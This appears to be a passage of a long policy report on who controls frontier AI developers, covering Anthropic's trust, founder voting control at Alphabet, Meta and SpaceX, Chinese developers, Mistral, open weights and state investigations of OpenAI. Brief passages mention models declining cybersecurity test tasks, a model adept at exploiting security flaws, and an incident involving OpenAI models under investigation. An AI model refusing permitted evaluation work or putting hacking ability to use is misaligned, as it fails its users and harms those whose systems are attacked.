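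Some legal scholars see the override as an advantage over OpenAI's design, because Anthropic's investors can end the trust if it goes badly wrong, whereas OpenAI's investors can't remove the Foundation. An override could also make investors more willing to fund the company and discourage trustees from acting rashly. This argument was stronger under the reported 85 percent rule, which would have required broad agreement among shareholders. An override that founders and employees can use alone protects investors less than it protects the people running Anthropic, whom the trust is supposed to restrain.

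The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, attacked Anthropic more broadly on November 18, the day before the company's shares began trading. In a statement titled "MisAnthropic," the center called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of using its reputation for safety to win people's confidence while abandoning earlier commitments and racing to build AI that can improve itself. The center also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

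The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, both Nobel laureates, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They agreed about Anthropic but not about what it should do instead, since some wanted AI development to slow down and others wanted it to speed up. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI, also signed.

Dario Amodei had answered similar criticism a few weeks earlier in a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, which thezvi describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political support, including delaying its Mythos model, using very strict filters against biological misuse, refusing to sell to companies based in China, supporting a California AI safety law and clashing with the Pentagon. thezvi accepts that the decisions led to these losses, but thinks other considerations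 forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Amodei's examples are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up money for safety. They are weaker evidence that its system of control works, because the trust is not known to have forced any of these decisions on unwilling founders.

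## Founder voting control at Google, Meta and SpaceX

The founders of Google, Meta and SpaceX hold shares with ten votes each, which let them choose directors and block a sale even if most other investors disagree. Unlike Anthropic's founders, who share control of the board with a trust, they share control with nobody outside their companies.

### The arithmetic of ten-vote shares

All three companies have Class A shares, which carry one vote, and Class B shares, which carry ten. Public investors buy Class A, while founders and a few other insiders hold nearly all of Class B.

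Suppose a founder owns a fraction *x* of all the shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote. The founder then casts 10*x* votes for every 1 − *x* that the others cast:

founder's share of the vote = 10*x* ÷ (10*x* + 1 − *x*)

If a founder owns a fraction *x* of the company in ten-vote shares and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founder has a majority of the votes when 10*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, or when *x* is above 1/11 (about 9.1 percent). A 5 percent stake gives 34 percent of the vote, and a 20 percent stake gives 71 percent.

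Nonvoting shares lower the threshold further. If a fraction *n* of all shares has no vote, and the founder's shares all have ten, the others cast only 1 − *x* − *n* votes. The founder then has a majority if

*x* > (1 − *n*) ÷ 11

About 45 percent of Alphabet's shares are nonvoting Class C shares, so the threshold there is 5 percent. If Larkspur had the same mix of shares, Ms. Ode could outvote everyone else with about ten votes per share instead of more than 19.

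Nonvoting shares also let a company pay its staff in stock without diluting the founders' votes. Alphabet pays employees in Class C stock, and its shareholders approved another 200 million of these shares for employee pay in June 2026. Selling Class A shares does dilute the founders' votes, but slowly. Class B carried 58.9 percent of Alphabet's votes in April 2026 and 58.8 percent after the company's share offering later that year, according to the offering document published by the investment bank Stifel.

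Founders lose votes much faster when they sell their own Class B shares. At Alphabet, these become Class A shares when sold, so for each share sold, the founder loses ten votes and the buyer gains one.

### What the founders own

The voting figures for Alphabet and Meta come from Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) and Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the companies send to their shareholders before a vote. Elon Musk's figure comes from SpaceX's May prospectus, as reported by investingLive (2026). The economic shares are calculated from share counts.

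| Founder | Company | Share of all stock | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Page | Alphabet | at least 3.2% | 27.4% |
| Sergey Brin | Alphabet | about 5.9% | 25.3% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 13.5% | 60.8% |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | about 50% | 85.1% |

Page's 3.2 percent counts only Class B shares, because the proxy statement leaves out nonvoting stock. Brin's figure includes about 360 million Class C shares, which appear in Alphabet's *Director's Dealing 2026* (2026). If Page owns Class C stock in the same proportion as Brin, his stake is about 6.4 percent and the two founders together own about 12 percent.

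Page and Brin have a majority only when they agree. If they voted on opposite sides, the other shareholders, with 47 percent of the votes, would decide. They would lose their joint majority by selling about 71 million Class B shares, less than a tenth of those they hold. They can sell Class C shares instead without losing any votes.

Zuckerberg can decide Meta's shareholder votes without anyone else's agreement. If the ten-vote shares he sold became one-vote shares, as Alphabet's do, he could sell almost a third of his stake before it fell to the 9.1 percent threshold for majority control.

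Musk's economic share has to be worked out from his votes. He held 12.3 percent of Class A and 93.6 percent of Class B. If there are *b* Class B shares for every Class A share, then:

(0.123 + 9.36*b*) ÷ (1 + 10*b*) = 0.851

This gives *b* ≈ 0.86 and a stake of (0.123 + 0.936 × 0.86) ÷ 1.86, or about 50 percent. The figures for Musk's votes and stake appear to predate the June listing, which would have lowered both. If SpaceX sold new Class A shares equal to 5 percent of the existing total, for example, his votes would fall to about 84 percent and his stake to about 47 percent. In an earlier letter reported by Fortune (2026), fund overseers put his share at 79 percent of the votes and 42 percent of the equity.

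If every share carried one vote, Musk would still have almost half the votes at SpaceX because his stake is so large, while Zuckerberg would have 13.5 percent at Meta. The ten-vote shares therefore matter more at Meta and Alphabet than at SpaceX, where Musk gets more of his protection from other terms in the charter.

### Where the AI developers sit

Google DeepMind is part of Google, which Alphabet owns outright. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, so the head of DeepMind answers to him. Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up their management jobs in December 2019 but remain directors. If they wanted to stop a release and Pichai refused, they would have to persuade the board to overrule him, or elect directors who would.

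As Meta's chief executive and board chair, Zuckerberg can direct the company's AI work himself. He created Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025 and chose Alexandr Wang to lead that work. Meta (2026) announced the lab's first model in its first-quarter 2026 results. Meta's directors could in theory dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then use his voting control to replace them.

SpaceX runs its AI business as a division. Musk is the company's chief executive, chief technical officer and board chair, according to Fortune (2026), so whoever runs the division answers to him at both executive and board level.

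Below the top executives, each company has had its own process for dangerous models:

- Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council, would review plans for handling a dangerous capability.
- Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, left it to a leadership team to approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.
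- xAI planned in its 2025 Risk Management Framework to make individual "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers.

All of these people work for the company whose models they review. A founder who controls the company can change the process or replace the people in it.

The boards of Alphabet and Meta have committees that cover AI among many other subjects. Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 to oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. It met once that year. Meta's audit and privacy committee oversees product compliance, including for products that use generative AI. Meta also created a risk and strategy committee in June 2025 to advise the board on balancing growth against risk. It met twice that year.

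The published duties of these committees are oversight and advice, and do not include the power to halt a release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has. The difference may matter less than it seems, because Zuckerberg can vote out the directors on any Meta board committee.

Most directors at Meta (11 of 12) and Alphabet (7 of 10) count as independent under stock exchange rules, which means they have no job at the company or other tie that would compromise their judgment. An independent director may still have been elected with the founder's votes. Assuming Zuckerberg voted all his shares for director John Elkann at Meta's May 2026 meeting, about 55 percent of the other votes were withheld from Elkann, who kept his seat.

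### DeepMind's attempt at independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, and DeepMind's founders later spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that one idea was to use a form common among nonprofits, because the founders thought no single company should control powerful AI. DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that Google had called off the talks.

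Google already owned DeepMind and paid for its research, so it had little reason to give up control. DeepMind's founders could have resigned, but the lab's models and computers would have stayed with Google. Anthropic's founders created their trust while they still controlled the company and could make investors accept it as a condition of buying shares.

Google then tightened its hold on DeepMind in April 2023, when Pichai merged it with Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory, and put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge. The merger gave Hassabis more researchers and a more central position at Google. But it also made DeepMind harder to separate from Google, because any promise of independence would now cover the team that builds Google's main AI products.

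### How SpaceX came to own a frontier developer

Musk assembled his AI business through mergers between companies he already controlled. xAI acquired X Holdings, the owner of his social network, in March 2025. SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. xAI had given up its benefit-corporation status almost two years earlier. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both deals as transactions between companies "under common control."

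The second merger gave xAI access to the money of a much larger company, SpaceX, which had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025. But SpaceX's losses grew from $528 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its AI division was among those losing money. Public investors who wanted to own part of a rocket and satellite company now also had to help fund frontier AI.

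SpaceX published its prospectus on May 20 and listed on Nasdaq in June. Its charter gives Musk three kinds of protection.

SpaceX's Class B shareholders elect a majority of the board by themselves, and all shareholders vote on the remaining directors. Musk has a majority in both votes. He can choose most directors for as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, even if he loses his overall majority.

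Musk could keep most of SpaceX's Class B votes for a long time because other holders own only 6.4 percent of Class B. If his Class B shares became Class A when he sold them, he could keep that majority with a stake of about 3 percent of the company, unless the charter sets a higher minimum.

Second, only Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive or chair. The fund overseers pointed out that he can be dismissed only if he votes against himself. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called the provision "not common" because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Musk is better protected than Zuckerberg, because Meta's directors could at least dismiss Zuckerberg and force him to replace them in public.

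Third, SpaceX is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and has chosen to use the exemptions, so it does not need a majority of independent directors or an independent compensation committee. Before the listing, its directors included SpaceX's finance chief and several long-standing investors, one of whom, Ira Ehrenpreis, also sits on Tesla's board, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO*. Another director was Donald Harrison, an executive at Google, which competes with SpaceX in AI and rents computing capacity from it. Harrison has a reason to be less deferential to Musk than a friend would be, but his employer's interests may conflict with SpaceX's.

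SpaceX's move to Texas also weakened the courts as a check on Musk. He moved the company out of Delaware after a judge there struck down his Tesla pay package, a decision that a higher court later reversed. SpaceX's bylaws require most lawsuits to go to the Texas Business Court, which opened in 2024, or to mandatory arbitration. Ann Lipton, a law professor quoted in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk will be king at SpaceX*, said that in most cases "there isn't going to be a lawsuit."

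At a company with a controlling founder, a lawsuit is often the only way for other shareholders to hold the founder to account. Meta shareholders, who could not outvote Zuckerberg, sued in Delaware, accusing the board of failing to prevent privacy violations. Zuckerberg and other Meta directors agreed in November 2025 to settle for $190 million.

Investors might have demanded better terms before the listing by refusing to buy, but a new Nasdaq rule had made that harder. The rule lets very large companies join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days instead of three months. Funds that track the index must then buy the shares, whatever their managers think of the charter. Whitehead argues in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* that this reduced the bargaining power of fund managers who choose what they buy.

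### Shareholder proposals on AI

Several shareholder proposals on AI went to a vote at Alphabet's and Meta's 2026 annual meetings, and none passed. Neither company publishes results by share class, so support among independent shareholders has to be estimated. The Alphabet estimates, from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), assume that every Class B share was voted as the board recommended. The Meta estimates are calculated from Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), assuming that Zuckerberg voted all his shares against each proposal.

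| Company | Proposal | Support overall | Support among other shareholders (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of the data used for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet | Add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta | Report on oversight of the data used for AI | 10.1% | 32.5% |
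| Meta | Assess the data-protection risks of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.1% |
| Alphabet | One vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Meta | One vote per share | 26.4% | 84.7% |

The founders' votes made the AI proposals look much less popular than they were among other investors, but even the most popular one would have failed if Class B shares had not been counted. The founders' votes did defeat the proposals for equal voting, which nearly all of Alphabet's other shareholders and a large majority of Meta's supported.

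In the proposal most relevant to control of AI, a Canadian church pension plan asked Alphabet to make its audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI. Alphabet replied that the whole board was responsible for AI risks, that existing committees already covered them and that its directors had unusual technical expertise. The proposal won only about one in nine of the independent votes. Some investors may have agreed that the new risk committee was enough, or objected to prescribing how the board organizes itself.

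Equal voting would therefore not necessarily make these companies more cautious about AI. The proposals were for reports and oversight, and none would have had Alphabet or Meta delay a model or pause training. Investors who won't vote for a report seem unlikely to vote for a delay or pause that could cost billions of dollars.

Equal voting would still let shareholders remove directors after a serious failure, when investors might behave differently. Shareholders could also learn more without a change in voting rights. The Illinois State Treasurer asked Meta to report its voting results by share class in a letter published by ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors. The proposal won 20 percent of the vote overall and about 64 percent excluding Zuckerberg's votes. Meta said its existing disclosures were enough.

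### One person's judgment

Alphabet's board defends founder control mainly by arguing that the share structure protects the company from short-term pressure and makes it easier to pursue large, risky projects such as AI. Meta's board makes a similar argument, and Meta's recent history gives it some support. According to supporters of equal voting, Meta lost $214 billion in market value in October 2025 when investors were alarmed by its spending on AI. A chief executive who could be dismissed might have cut that spending in response.

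But companies without controlling founders have made similar bets. Amazon and Microsoft give each share one vote, and both have spent enormous sums on data centers. Founder control may make long-term investment easier, but it isn't necessary. A founder who is willing to wait for profits is also not necessarily cautious about danger. Zuckerberg's votes would protect him equally well whether he delayed a model for a year at great cost or released it against the advice of his safety staff.

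This freedom still has some value for safety. A founder with a majority of the votes can give up profit without worrying about being replaced, unlike the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the earlier example of a three-month delay that would cost $2 billion, Zuckerberg would lose about $270 million through his own shares, but nobody could dismiss him for choosing to wait.

Founder control also makes it clear who is responsible. After OpenAI's July 2026 incident, outsiders could not find out what its safety committee had known. If a Meta model caused comparable damage, everyone would know who could have prevented it. Whitehead, a policy fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, adds that more conventional arrangements can fail too, since most banks that collapsed in the financial crisis had met good-governance standards on paper.

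Whitehead nonetheless thinks founder control is dangerous at frontier AI companies, because it makes one person's judgment the final safeguard. The founder may be wrong, and employees and directors, who are best placed to notice, can object but can't overrule him. Knowing whom to blame is of limited use if nobody can remove that person. Employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but OpenAI's employees were trying to bring a chief executive back, and employees might not act together to restrain one.

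The danger differs among the three companies. Alphabet's chief executive is not a founder, and its two founders must agree before they can force a decision on everyone else. At Meta, Zuckerberg is both chief executive and controlling shareholder, but the directors keep the formal right to dismiss him and shareholders can still sue in Delaware's courts. Both of these safeguards are weaker at SpaceX.

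Public pension funds and other investors want time limits on special voting rights. The Council of Institutional Investors, an American association of large shareholders, recommends phasing them out over seven years. A seven-year limit starting at Google's stock market listing in 2004 would have ended Page and Brin's voting majority in 2011, before Google bought DeepMind. At SpaceX, a limit on the ten-vote shares alone would change less, because Musk owns about half the company. To weaken his control further, the limit would also have to end his protection from dismissal and Class B shareholders' right to choose most of the board.

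## Developers in China and Europe

Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, at least as firmly as Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. He does so through partnerships, whereas Zuckerberg holds shares that carry ten votes each. Founders also run several other leading Chinese developers, but the government can intervene in these companies without owning much of their stock. Europe's main developer, the French company Mistral, is far smaller than the American leaders. Most of these companies publish their models' weights, so their work spreads well beyond their customers.

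### DeepSeek's founder and his investors

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang co-founded and that paid for DeepSeek's early research. Liang held nearly 90 percent of DeepSeek before it first took outside money in June 2026, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. That round raised about 51 billion yuan and valued the company at about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion). Liang invested about 20 billion yuan of his own money (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). The internet company Tencent invested about 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion.

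Most of the outside investors put their money into a limited partnership instead of buying shares in DeepSeek directly. Liang manages the partnership and makes its decisions. The investors share the gains but have no votes, and they must hold their stakes for five years.

DeepSeek used the same design in the autumn for a much larger round, raising 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion). The new partnership has 31 outside investors and owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, according to company registry data reported by 郑 (2026) in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. Liang owns 99 percent of the managing partner, a company that holds only 0.0001 percent of the partnership.

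Liang's own economic stake has to be estimated. If all the money bought new shares and he has sold none, then:

after June: 90% × (1 − 51 ÷ 400) + 20 ÷ 400 ≈ 84%

after the autumn: 84% × (1 − 0.173) ≈ 69%

With 69 percent, he would win an ordinary shareholder vote even if the investors could vote. The partnerships would matter more if he later sold much of his stake, because the investors still could not combine to outvote him.

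China's government-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund got better terms than DeepSeek's other investors. It invested directly in the company, has votes and can sell at any time, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. The fund had considered leading the round but invested only about $150 million, which bought 0.25 percent of the company at the June valuation.

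*DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026) reports that state-backed investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life, supplied about 27 percent of the money in the second round, up from 2 percent in the first. Their combined stake from that round comes to about 4.7 percent of DeepSeek (27 percent of 17.3 percent) and carries no votes. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that some state investors stayed out because they would not accept the partnership structure, and that those that invested could negotiate almost nothing and received limited information. State-owned companies that accepted such terms do not direct the founder as shareholders, though he may still have to listen to the government in its other roles.

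### Who controls the other Chinese developers

| Developer | Main owners | Who chooses the leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Public shareholders | A partnership of senior managers, which nominates most directors |
| ByteDance | Global investors (about 60%), founder Zhang Yiming (about 20%), employees (about 20%) | Zhang, who reportedly has most of the votes |
| Moonshot | Founder Yang Zhilin, Alibaba, Tencent and investment funds | Not public |
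| Z.ai | Its founders, technology companies, city government funds and public shareholders | The founders' group has the most influence |
| MiniMax | Founder Yan Junjie, Alibaba, Tencent and public shareholders | The founders, whose shares carry extra votes |

Alibaba's arrangement lets managers nominate directors regardless of the managers' shareholdings. Shareholders still vote on the nominees, so the arrangement is weaker than the OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint directors on its own.

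Z.ai and MiniMax have disclosed the most about themselves because both are listed companies. Z.ai began at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and several Chinese cities have bought stakes in it through their investment companies. By June, Z.ai had a market value of $95 billion and MiniMax $17.7 billion. Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, after a private round that valued it at about $50 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. It should disclose its founder's voting rights when it lists.

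Tencent has invested in DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, and Alibaba has invested in all of these except DeepSeek. Both companies also train their own models and sell cloud computing, as do Anthropic's investors Amazon and Google. China's AI industry therefore has fewer independent owners than developers.

### What the Chinese state can do

A "golden share" is a small stake, usually about 1 percent, that a state body buys in a private company along with special rights. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund linked to China's internet regulator, bought 1 percent of the ByteDance subsidiary that holds important licenses for its Chinese apps. The buyer also gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. In 2023 the Financial Times reported a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary.

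Both stakes are in media businesses, and no public evidence shows that either stake or the director has changed what ByteDance or Alibaba trains. The director holds one of three board seats, so he cannot win a vote alone, but he can learn of plans early and tell his colleagues what regulators want. Accounts of DeepSeek's two funding rounds do not mention a golden share. The national AI fund holds less than 1 percent, and no account mentions a board seat for it.

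Model registration gives the state more direct power. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. The regulator can therefore keep a chatbot off the Chinese market. The rules do not cover models that a developer keeps for its own research, so they regulate launches much more than training.

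Chinese law also requires companies to let Communist Party members organize at work and to support their activities. Alibaba and ByteDance have party committees. The law gives such committees a formal role in major decisions at state-owned companies, but not at private ones. Outsiders can only infer how much a committee's objection to a model would count.

Evidence of travel limits comes mostly from unnamed sources. In early 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been told to hand over their passports, and The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised AI executives not to visit the United States. Such limits make it harder for researchers to leave for a foreign competitor. No published rule shows how many people they cover.

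Beijing also influences corporate structure. Many Chinese startups raised foreign money through holding companies in the Cayman Islands, which the government now presses them to give up before listing. Moonshot is dissolving its Cayman company and moving investors' stakes to its main Chinese company, according to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*. The official aim is better transparency and governance. The change also makes the investors direct shareholders of a company under Chinese law, so they lose some of the protection the offshore company gave them.

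The Straits Times, citing The Information, reported that regulators have opened a data-security investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot. Both companies want to go public, so the investigation gives officials leverage over them, but there is no evidence that officials opened it for that reason.

The Chinese state's best-documented powers let it block or delay actions such as a product launch or a stock market listing. It is harder to show that officials choose what a private developer trains. DeepSeek has helped Huawei and other Chinese chip companies make their products better at running large models. This suits Beijing's goal of technological self-sufficiency, but it also suits DeepSeek, which has trouble getting enough foreign chips.

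### The scale of Chinese AI

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute. If that share applied to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned about a million, roughly as many as Meta's AI lab alone had. Epoch AI counts chips by the owner's home country, whether or not the state owns them. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, so Chinese developers can use somewhat more than 5 percent.

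The gap is even wider between individual sites. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, but Horinger's Huawei chips provide only about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, less than half of what Nvidia's GB200s provide. Epoch expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

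Huawei cannot quickly make up the difference by producing more chips, mainly because its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, is limited. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these gaps would put Huawei's total output of computing power at about 1 percent of Nvidia's.

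Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia while they look for domestic alternatives, according to Epoch AI's analysis of more than 1,600 job postings at six companies. DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partway through the autumn round, partly because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive. But Fortune (2026) reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese processors.

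China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to an October 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. They also have less money to invest. DeepSeek's two funding rounds raised about $23 billion, while Anthropic raised $65 billion in May alone.

An AI developer can have many users without earning much from them. At one point in mid-July 2026, Chinese companies supplied all five of the most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among many models. The ranking favors cheap Chinese models because OpenRouter's customers care about price and can switch easily, and it excludes use by customers who pay OpenAI or Anthropic directly.

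### Mistral

Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round, together with the investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Earlier shareholders include Nvidia, the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, which led the previous round.

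Governments have invested in Mistral too. Luxembourg bought shares in the September round, and Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, added to its stake. The European Commission is among the backers of the Scaleup Europe Fund, according to The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation*. Together, the investors in the round bought at most about 14 percent of the company. Mistral did not disclose the individual stakes or how many votes its founders have, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement who has the power to replace its chief executive, Arthur Mensch.

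Its largest model, Mistral Large 4, has about a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time. Mistral trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centers, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. If each chip equals 2.5 H100s and runs at 35 percent utilization, the formula used earlier for Grok 4 gives:

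4,000 × 2.5 × 1,460 hours × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 35% ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is less than 4% of Grok 4's training compute, which puts Mistral far below the largest runs. At $2 per H100-hour, the compute would cost about $29 million. The estimate excludes experiments and later post-training.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Mistral's Large 4 as the best model from outside the United States and China, with a score of 38 on its general index. Xiaomi's best model scored 46, Z.ai's 45 and Moonshot's 44, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. A Z.ai model about a third the size of Large 4 scored 42. Large 4 came first on one cybersecurity test, solving 82 percent of tasks, but was much weaker on two others. The top OpenAI and Anthropic models scored about zero on that first test because they declined tasks,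 so the result is weak evidence of which model is more capable.

### What open weights change

Mistral published Large 4's weights in October 2026, and Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek also release their models' weights. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model and train it further, within the terms of the license, and the developer cannot take the copies back.

Using the largest models still takes a lot of hardware. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up 753 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least ten. At $2 per chip-hour, ten chips cost $20 an hour, which is affordable for a company and far less than the cost of training. People without this hardware can use the model through a cloud company, and several cloud companies can compete to offer it.

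A user can teach an open model a new skill or remove some of its refusals, but the original developer has already chosen its training data, size and methods. The developer also decides whether to make another version and when to release it. For example, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Mistral planned a test period of about three weeks with software developers, security experts and government authorities.

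Open models also trail the best closed ones. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found its predecessor, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In October 2025, Epoch estimated an average lag of about three months across many subjects. Epoch's two estimates cover different skills and dates, so they do not show that the gap has grown.

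A six-month lag matters little to a company that wants help with routine programming. Open weights can also protect the company from losing access, because nobody can cut off a model it already has on its own computers. In 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to American citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the restrictions, at as little as a quarter of the cost of comparable closed models.

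For these users, open weights make the concentration of training matter less. Open weights limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge for older capabilities and make it harder for any single supplier to exclude a customer.

But most of the best open models come from a small group of companies too. Four of the top five were Chinese in August 2026, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that open models strengthen China's industry by making AI cheap to use in factories, logistics and robots. If so, Chinese developers have official encouragement to keep publishing, but the policy could change. Mensch warns customers that Chinese models have unclear upgrade schedules and that Beijing might restrict their export. He sells a competing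 product, but the risk is real, because a downloaded model falls behind newer ones within months even though customers can keep using it.

Open weights do even less to give others a say in decisions about the most advanced AI. The companies with the most compute still choose which new capabilities to pursue, and their staff can use the results first. Open models also depend partly on closed ones, because followers such as MiniMax train on the output of the leading companies' models.

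The lag also matters for safety. If OpenAI's safety committee held back a model with a dangerous hacking ability, a developer elsewhere might publish the weights of a model with the same ability half a year later. The committee's decision would give software makers time to fix their security flaws, but it could not prevent the other release.

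## What governments and courts can compel

A government can make demands of every developer in its jurisdiction, while OpenAI's safety committee can hold back only OpenAI's models. In 2026 American officials sued OpenAI, shut Anthropic out of military work and caused Anthropic to take its newest models offline. They relied mostly on laws written for other purposes, because neither federal nor California law makes any official responsible for approving new models.

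### The attorneys general of California and Delaware

Members of the public can't sue OpenAI's directors for neglecting its mission, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California can act on the public's behalf because OpenAI's parent is a charity. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice. California's attorney general has authority over out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California, as OpenAI's parent does.

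The restructuring agreements give California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, plenty of information but little direct control. Under the California Department of Justice memorandum, his office can meet OpenAI's senior managers every quarter and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. The Foundation must give him 21 days' notice of a change of control or mission, and that period doesn't begin until he has all the material facts. He can hire experts to study the proposed change at the Foundation's expense. But the memorandum provides for no fines and gives him no veto, so if he objected to the change, he would have to ask the San Francisco Superior Court to stop it.

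He could also threaten to reopen the restructuring. He agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out nothing material, and he reserved all his rights. In charity cases generally, courts can also remove directors or make them repay misused assets. But undoing the restructuring would be drastic because investors have since committed $122 billion to the new company, and a judge would probably prefer a narrower order. California also has an economic interest in OpenAI's success. The memorandum commits the company to keeping its headquarters in the state and mentions thousands of jobs.

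California and Delaware are both investigating OpenAI. Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and soon afterward served OpenAI with a subpoena, a binding demand for information, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Delaware has also served a subpoena, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). The subpoenas could establish what the safety committee knew before the attack. OpenAI said it looked forward to giving California the information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

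In his lawsuit of November 16, Bonta asks for an injunction and civil penalties. A judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which Bonta can't do by himself under the memorandum. The case is a few weeks old.

Other inquiries don't depend on OpenAI's charitable parent, so officials can extend them to its competitors. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission is examining the dangers that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers pose to consumers, and that Iowa's attorney general leads 15 states seeking information about the Hugging Face attack. In June, 42 attorneys general were already investigating how OpenAI handles user safety, data and children (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

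### Safety laws in California and the European Union

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act set special duties for developers of the largest models. Illinois and New York have laws similar to California's. In the table, SB 53's revenue test and reporting deadlines come from Fortune (2026), and the other terms come from the laws themselves.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute that triggers the duties | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the European Commission can also designate smaller models |
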